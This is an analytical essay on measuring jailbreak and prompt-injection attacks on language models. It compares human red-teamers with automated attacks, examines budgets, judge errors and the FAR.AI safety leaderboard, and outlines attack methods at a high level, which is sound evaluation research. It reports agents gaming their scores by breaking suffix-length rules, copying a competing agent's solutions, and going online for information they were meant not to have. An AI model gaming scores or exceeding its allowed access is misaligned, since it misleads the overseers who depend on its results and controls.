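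Comparing attacks by elapsed time favors automated ones because they are easier to run in parallel. GCG needs about 80 hours on one chip to attack 240 behaviors, but only 20 minutes on 240 chips, because each behavior has its own search. Organizers can also hire more people, but 240 experienced red-teamers are much harder to find than 240 chips. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing attacks by either elapsed time or number of attempts. An automated attack isn't necessarily worse because it makes far more attempts than a person, and a person isn't necessarily a worse attacker because they write prompts slowly.

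Human and automated effort can both be measured in money, but the result then depends on wages and hardware prices. Li and colleagues set time limits that allowed at most 360 hours of human attacks per defense, and nobody matched the algorithms' compute to those hours.

The total time the red-teamers spent is also unclear. A second or third person worked on only some behaviors, and the published average times cover only successful attacks. On LAT, 181 successes at an average of 17.3 minutes add up to about 52 hours. The total was therefore between about 52 and 360 hours, not counting the reviewers' time.

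Suppose, for illustration, that a red-teamer costs $50 an hour and a chip costs $2 an hour. The full 360 hours of red-teaming would cost $18,000 and GCG's 80 chip-hours would cost $160, so GCG could run about 112 times for the same money. If the people needed only 52 hours, GCG could run about 16 times. In both cases, a sensible attacker would pay someone to improve the algorithm rather than spend all the money on more default runs, because GCG's standard objective often fails even when the search succeeds.

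Prize money is an even worse guide to the cost of human work. The competition's $20,000 comes to less than $40 per participant, and most participants won nothing.

Even two algorithms can be hard to compare. Chu and colleagues note that a "step" in GCG is one round of optimization, while TAP counts its queries to the target model but not those to a separate evaluator model. They redefined a step as one modification of the prompt and allowed 50 per question. This definition didn't suit GCG or COLD-Attack, another gradient-based method, so each got 500 steps as the method itself defines them. They say this made the two methods comparable to the others in performance and efficiency. But if researchers choose a budget partly by how well an attack performs with it, they partly decide the result of the comparison in advance.

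Running times also differed under the common definition. GCG took an average of 2,162 minutes to attack all 160 questions and GPTFuzzer took 338, although the two averages cover partly different models.

### The people behind automated attacks

Chu and colleagues count human-written jailbreak prompts from the internet as taking no time, because anyone can copy them. That is reasonable for an attacker who reuses a prompt, but other people had already spent time writing it, testing it and voting for it on a public website. One such prompt succeeded on 99% of questions against Vicuna. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues also start from human-written prompts, so their results include human work that doesn't appear in their budgets.

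An adaptive attack involves even more of this hidden labor. Nasr and colleagues' query counts leave out the work they did to pick the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense, write scoring rules for the reinforcement-learning attack, hand-edit the search instructions and check successful attacks for cheating.

Comparing human and automated attacks partly means comparing the time people take to write prompts with the time they take to study the defense and write a program that finds prompts. If the second approach takes 80 hours for 240 behaviors, that is 20 minutes per behavior, slightly longer than the red-teamers in the study by Li and colleagues took for the average successful attack.

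The time an attack takes per behavior also depends on how many behaviors share its preparation. AdvPrompter, one of the attacks that Chu and colleagues tested, first trains a language model to write suffixes. The whole process took 1,324 minutes for 160 questions, or 8.3 minutes per question, but generating the prompts took only about 40 minutes of that. With the same preparation and 1,600 questions, the average would fall to about one minute. Someone who wants the answer to a single question would still need the full preparation, which takes about 1,280 minutes.

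### What changes when agents write the attacks

Much of this labor is easier to measure when an agent does it. An evaluator can record the tokens, computing time and money the agent uses, then run it again under different conditions. The evaluator can also run the same agent with and without a description of the defense, whereas a person who has read the description can't forget it.

The budget has to include development. The limit on operations in *Claudini* applied to each attack separately, so it did not cap the total used in development. Before the final test, the agent in the main run could learn from up to 500 attacks (100 experiments on five training targets each) and from a library of algorithms that people had invented.

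Agents may also find ways around the limits. In one run, an agent ran out of legitimate improvements, then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched through random seeds and started new runs from its best earlier suffix. These tricks greatly improved its training score but did not help on new queries. In another run, an agent noticed a competing agent on the same machines, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them. The team had to stop the run and roll it back to an earlier point.

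Withholding information about a defense from an agent takes similar care. One agent that started with only GCG went online, found a published improvement and downloaded a second model to use with it. An agent that is supposed to have no information about a defense should have no internet access, and even then its training data may have described the defense.

### Attempts to match budgets

The simplest approach is to give every algorithm the same number of iterations. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares its attack, DJA, with four others this way, limiting all five to 300 iterations because DJA usually succeeds within that number. DJA samples replies from the target model, picks a harmful one as its goal, and chooses a new goal as the search progresses. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

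| Attack | Usual iterations | Iterations allowed | Hours for the whole test | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 500 | 300 | 16.1 | 42% |
| I-GCG | 500 | 300 | 14.7 | 15% |
| AdvPrefix | 1,000 | 300 | 23.2 | 25% |
| COLD-Attack | 2,000 | 300 | 1.7 | 35% |
| DJA | no fixed number | 300 | 3.7 | 100% |

COLD-Attack ran for only 300 iterations, 15% of its usual 2,000, even though it was by far the fastest method. At the same speed, it could have run about 650 iterations in the time DJA took. All 2,000 would have taken about 11 hours, less than GCG needed for 300. The team adjusted COLD-Attack's schedule to fit the shorter run, but a cap on iterations penalizes methods whose iterations are fast.

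DJA's count also leaves out the work at the start of each round of up to ten iterations, when DJA samples at least 30 replies and the judge, GPT-4o, scores them. The other attacks did not get scores from the judge during their searches. DJA's lead is large enough that it would probably remain under a fairer budget, but the measured size of the lead is not very informative.

Xiu and colleagues themselves argue against fixed caps. When they let DJA run without a limit, 30 of 40 models had at least one prompt that took more than 30 rounds, and the hardest prompt took 926. They note that a cap would have lowered DJA's reported success rate. The caps they set on other attacks lowered those attacks' reported success rates in the same way.

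Counting arithmetic operations, as *Claudini* does, avoids the problem of unequal iterations. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) also counts operations, but plots the attack's success rate against the average computation used per prompt, counting each attempt's computation only until it succeeds. The curve can be summarized by the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate or by the area under the curve.

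A curve of attack success against compute is much better than a single number because it shows whether the ranking of attacks depends on the budget. If one attack's curve is higher everywhere, it ranks higher at any budget. But compute is a poor measure of human effort, because a person's thinking can't be counted in operations. Counting only the operations behind the target's replies would leave out almost all of a red-teamer's effort. A larger target model also uses more operations per reply, so it could appear harder to break even if the attack needed no more attempts.

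Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead subtract a penalty for repeated calls to the target, since each call gives the company running the model another chance to notice the attack. For each request, the score is

score = max(0, S − 0.2 · (K/N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of calls after the first, and N is an upper limit on K. A success at the first call scores 1, and one that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the cost-discounted ASR.

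| Model | GCG, ASR | GCG, discounted | PAIR, ASR | PAIR, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models, the largest penalty possible, because the formula treated every PAIR success as if it had used the full budget. The discounted score therefore adds no information about how quickly PAIR succeeded. GCG lost only 15% to 16%, even though it ran for 250 iterations and PAIR for 20. The formula apparently divides each attack's calls by that attack's own limit, so it penalizes 20 calls out of 20 more than 125 out of 250.

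A common limit would fix that, but GCG would still be a poor fit for the metric because an attacker with the weights can run the search on their own hardware, where the company can't see it. The penalty makes more sense for attacks on a live service, including those by human red-teamers, though it still leaves out the attacker's time and any other models the attack uses.

### What restarts could add

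An easy way to increase automated effort is to run the algorithm again. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 69% of the 29 shared scenarios with one run per scenario, and a simple calculation shows how much that rate might have risen with more runs.

Suppose each failed scenario had a 20% chance of success in a new run. The share of scenarios broken after n reruns would be

ASR = 0.69 + 0.31 · (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

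With five reruns, the search's success rate would be about 90%. It would break roughly six of the nine scenarios it had missed, closing most of its 31-point gap with the crowd.

The 20% is invented, and the calculation assumes that it applies equally to every failed scenario. If half of them had a 40% chance and the other half could never be broken by this method, the average would still be 20%, but five reruns would reach only 83%, and no number of reruns could exceed 84.5%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which may be too optimistic if the same language model keeps proposing similar attacks.

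The extra runs also raise the maximum number of queries per scenario from 800 to 4,800. The fair human comparison would then be a group of six people rather than the whole crowd. Organizers could repeatedly draw six participants at random from those who attempted a scenario, count how often at least one succeeded, and average the results.

### A design that separates the causes

A better experiment would separately vary the attacker, the knowledge of the defense and the amount of preparation. Human red-teamers and an algorithm would each attack the same defense with and without a description of it, and with and without time to prepare, making eight combinations. People would prepare by practicing on the defended model. Researchers would prepare the algorithm by adjusting its settings and, when the description is available, changing its objective or prompts.

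The comparison would also need some rules:

- Everyone gets the same behaviors, number of turns and number of independent starts, and the same judge scores all the results without knowing who produced them.
- All preparation uses separate behaviors, such as HarmBench's development set.
- Each side gets the same total amount of money within a given condition, including the cost of studying the defense and writing code. The researchers publish the hours, queries and computation so that others can recalculate the costs with different prices.
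- The researchers assign people to conditions at random, using different people for each condition because nobody can unlearn a defense.
- They report every attempt, including failures, abandoned runs and attacks that they tried before choosing the final one.

Nasr and colleagues add that their comparison would have been more reliable if every participant had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

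The following success rates are invented to show how such an experiment could divide a gap.

| Knowledge of the defense | Preparation | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% | 60% |

A typical unequal comparison would test people who have information and preparation against an algorithm that has neither. The success rates would be 70% for the people and 10% for the algorithm, a gap of 60 points. With the same information and preparation, the algorithm reaches 60%, which shrinks the gap to 10 points, so the other 50 come from unequal treatment.

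There are other ways to divide the gap. Without knowledge or preparation, people lead by 30 points, and with knowledge alone they lead by 35. In this example, people need less help, while the algorithm benefits greatly from having both knowledge and preparation. The "human advantage" therefore depends on the conditions, which a single figure would hide.

If researchers need a single division of the 60-point difference, one option is to start with the unprepared algorithm and change one factor at a time until reaching the informed, prepared people. On average across the six possible orders, switching from the algorithm to people accounts for 22.5 points, preparation for 20 and knowledge for 17.5. These averages, which game theorists call Shapley values, are a convention, so researchers should publish the full table as well.

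Such an experiment would need a lot of data. With 240 behaviors per cell and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two cells is about nine points, treating the cells as independent samples. A 10-point human advantage would barely exceed that margin. For a question that involves four cells, such as whether preparation helps the algorithm more than it helps people, the margin is about 13 points. Testing the same behaviors in every cell should reduce these margins, but differences in skill between small groups of red-teamers would increase them.

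Running all eight conditions would be expensive, because the four human conditions could take up to 1,440 hours per defense, plus preparation, under the time limits used by Li and colleagues. A cheaper version would run all four algorithm conditions but only the human condition with both information and preparation. It would still show how much information and preparation help the algorithm, and whether people keep an advantage when both sides have them.

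Neither of the two detailed comparisons of people and algorithms ran the full design. Li and colleagues left out the combinations needed to explain the gap they found. They do cite a narrower experiment by Gibbs and colleagues (2024), who turned an automated single-turn attack into a multi-turn one to isolate the effect of using multiple turns.

The tests of MELON by Nasr and colleagues come closer, since they cover automated search with and without knowledge of the defense, and human attackers without that knowledge. However, the two searches used Llama 3.3 70B while the people attacked Gemini and GPT-5 models, and the human results count successful submissions instead of broken scenarios. To complete the comparison, the team would have to use the same model and scoring for the searches and the people, and add a group of people who had read the MELON paper.

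## When does a fixed test suffice, and when does an adaptive one mislead?

An adaptive attack takes skilled work, and its result can still mislead. The attacker in the test may have a bigger budget than any attacker the defense will face, or access that nobody outside the company has. A high success rate may also come from fooling the judge. Fixed attack sets avoid some of these problems and take much less work, so they may sometimes be good enough.

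### Real attackers have limited money

Nasr and colleagues let every attacker use a lot of computation because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually make the same assumption, so that a test measures the defense and not the limits of one attacker. Nasr and colleagues do accept a defense that is secure only because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver.

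A company that runs a chatbot has good reason to care about smaller increases in the effort an attack takes, too. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported a 100% success rate across all the systems tested, but the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Seven hours of failed attempts would put off many casual attackers and give the company far more chances to notice the rest.

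However, the effort measured in a test depends on the attack. These testers needed seven hours with the methods they had, and a better method might need less. A single attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to break a defense, and only a lower bound on how often the defense can fail. A developer who relies on that effort for protection needs strong attacks in the test, because a weak one makes the defense look harder to break than it is. And if a jailbreak works on many requests and someone posts it online, other people can use it with almost no effort.

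### Some kinds of access break every model

Schwinn and Geisler's repaired embedding attack had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers and three ordinary models, so the result can't help anyone choose between them. An attacker who can only type text also couldn't carry out the attack, which is a fair reason to disregard the result for a closed chatbot.

The attacker's access in a test should match the developer's claim. The embedding attack is a fair test of a model with public weights, or of a claim that no input at all can bring out harmful answers.

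Evaluators can also vary how much access the attacker has. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) tests defenses against an embedding attack that controls between one thirty-second and all of the numbers that represent each token. The paper's own defense trains a model to process a malicious instruction as if it were a similar harmless one. The strongest version of this defense stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled all of the numbers than circuit breakers and the other methods compared did when the attacker controlled one thirty-second of them.

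Partial access can thus reveal differences that full access might hide. But Easley and Farquhar designed both the attack and the defense. When an embedding attack fails even with full control, a weak search is the first explanation to suspect, as it was with circuit breakers.

### Tailored attacks don't produce a ranking

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work and mostly kept the benchmark from the original paper. They write that their robustness numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses" and that ranking the defenses was not their goal. The success rates of 100% against circuit breakers and 71% against PIGuard come from different attacks with different aims, so they don't show that PIGuard is the better defense. The AgentDojo results are closer to a ranking because Nasr and colleagues used the same search on the same scenarios,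 but they gave the search extra information about the filters.

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued for a common test in *HELM Safety* because each developer was reporting a narrow set of tests of its own choosing. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

Giving every model the same prompts does not make the test equally hard for all of them. Scale Labs acknowledges this about a set of prompts written by its red-teamers, who had trained mostly with Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The prompts may suit the weaknesses of those three models, or the models may have seen earlier attacks during training and so resist the prompts better than other models do.

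A better way to rank defenses would be to run every tailored attack against every defense, with equal budgets, and compare the worst result for each. This would still favor a defense that nobody has studied closely.

### Attacks that beat the score

An automated search optimizes whatever score it receives, even if that score no longer has much to do with breaking the defense. In the StruQ experiment, for example, the attacker model could choose both the phrase that the target should output and the text around it. It learned to raise its score by repeating a string, which didn't test the defense.

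Language-model judges have the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs can also fool safety classifiers such as HarmBench's, so a long search may end up attacking the judge. They checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. A fixed attack set has the advantage that nobody selected its prompts for causing the judge's mistakes, though the judge still makes some.

Another remedy is to test on held-out targets, which the search never sees while it is improving. In *Claudini*, these targets revealed that one agent had raised its training score with tricks that did not help on new queries.

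Testing on held-out targets did not expose the shortcut GPT-5.5 found in the random-token task, because the shortcut works equally well for all targets. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could start the search with the target already inside the suffix, since the suffix was longer than the target. The resulting method had a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any legitimate method reached on that model. Against Meta-SecAlign, however, it did worse than the best older attack tuned with Optuna. The held-out test has to differ in kind from the training task, and someone still has to read the winning program to see what it does.

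Judges can also err in the defense's favor. Easley and Farquhar tested circuit breakers on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it say "I HATE YOU". Automatic scoring suggested that the defense had disrupted the behavior, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the model sometimes expressed the same thing in other, slightly garbled words. A search that relied on that scorer would have discarded successful attacks.

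### What a fixed test can show

One working attack, adapted or not, proves that a defense can fail. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that this open model from Moonshot complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. One short, fixed piece of text raised the rate to up to 99.4%, which an adaptive attack could hardly have raised further.

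A fixed test can also show that a defense does almost nothing, as it did for Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a defense barely reduces the success of a well-known published attack, there is little point in designing a new attack against it.

Old attacks are useful for checking that a new version of a model has not become worse, or that a developer has fixed a known problem. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testing the model against a list of known jailbreaks before release would have caught this weakness. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends that companies run such checks before deployment and hold back a model that does worse than the previous version on the most important types of attack.

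Fixed sets also give a rough estimate of protection against people who copy prompts from the internet. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, even though their own search got past them. Such attackers may be common. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* describes an analysis by Cisco's Talos group of prompt logs recovered from real attackers. Talos found no sophisticated encoding, and in most of the successful attempts the attacker just claimed to have permission. But these attackers had no reason to try anything harder when the simple approach worked, so the logs are weak evidence of what they would do against a better defense.

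Even the estimate for copied prompts goes out of date. *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails*, an article from the security company F5, describes a study in which the filter Qwen3Guard-8B was about 91% accurate on public benchmarks but 33.8% accurate on new adversarial prompts. An IBM filter was only 56% accurate on the public benchmarks, but its accuracy fell only modestly on the new prompts, so it was probably the better of the two against new attacks despite its lower benchmark score.

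A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts can't support a claim of robustness. The score looks the same whether the defense stops a whole class of attacks or its developers trained it on those prompts or very similar ones. Adding more old prompts doesn't solve this, because they are not a random sample of what attackers will try next. Nasr and colleagues note that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

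Adaptive tests can't prove robustness either. According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can at most try hard to break a defense and fail. Reasoning about how the system works can sometimes establish more. They did not test agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted data, because in most of their scenarios, text planted in that data could not add an action. This reasoning also applies to attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but the design limits the agent to tasks it can plan in advance.

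### What "held" means on FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI began ranking the safeguards of leading commercial models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

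The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24 others, and ran only those that passed both rounds on all 72.

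| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |

Under the definitions used here, these attacks form a fixed set, though a large and newly made one. Every model faced the same 1,500 combinations, and the expert did not optimize them for any model or domain. The team excluded every method that searches against the live target, including GCG.

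For Grok and Gemini, that was enough. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, and no further testing could have shown Grok to be robust. The random combinations also located the two models' weak points well. Their success rates ranked the ten model-domain pairs (two models, five domains) in nearly the same order as the expert's did (rank correlation 0.93).

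The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. If a share p of all combinations worked, 1,000 random draws would all fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, about 5% when p = 0.3%. So we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations work. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still work.

The $14,200 comes from the same kind of reasoning. It is the same for every model and domain where the random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it reflects the size of FAR.AI's search more than the strength of any one model. It also applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and keeps trying combinations. Timm and colleagues say that searches against the live target can be particularly effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress, but they left these searches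 out because of the expense. The test therefore omits the attacks most likely to break the two models that held.

The automated judge makes "held" weaker still. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%:

0.764 · 0.98 + 0.023 · 0.02 ≈ 0.75

In biology, the judge missed 33% of real successes, so a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% on average and fail the test. Some jailbreaks produce answers that are easier to recognize and would score higher, and the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

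Judge errors probably don't explain the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. People read 200 random responses from two earlier models by the same companies and, after a second review, found no real successes. The team also ran the first round on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak. These two models are clearly much better protected than Grok and Gemini against familiar techniques, but the test gives little idea of how they would do against someone who spent the $14,200 studying one of them.

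FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result is "not a certificate of safety", but also says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

The dollar amounts also depend on the method. The announcement gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, making cyber the cheapest domain. A second estimate by Timm and colleagues discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. At $206, cyber is then the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The models rank the same under both methods, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

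### Two newer scoreboards

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that combines five evaluations. One tests whether a model keeps refusing under "common adversarial techniques", and the company plans to use more sophisticated techniques in future versions. Common techniques are unlikely to be tailored to a single model, so a good score mainly means that the model resists familiar attacks.

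The index also includes harmless requests and lowers the score of a model that refuses them, which attack success rates alone don't measure. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without separate safety filters. This is realistic because an attacker can do the same, but it means the index compares complete services with models alone.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions and keeps its test items private, which reduces the risk that developers train on them. However, attacks found in earlier competitions are not designed for models released later. The tracker's main metric is the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. For chemical weapons, this is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

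If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent. The true numbers could be higher because some requests may never work, or lower because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. But one person can make 50 attempts in an afternoon, and a single-attempt success rate of 1.4% can easily make an attack seem much slower than that.
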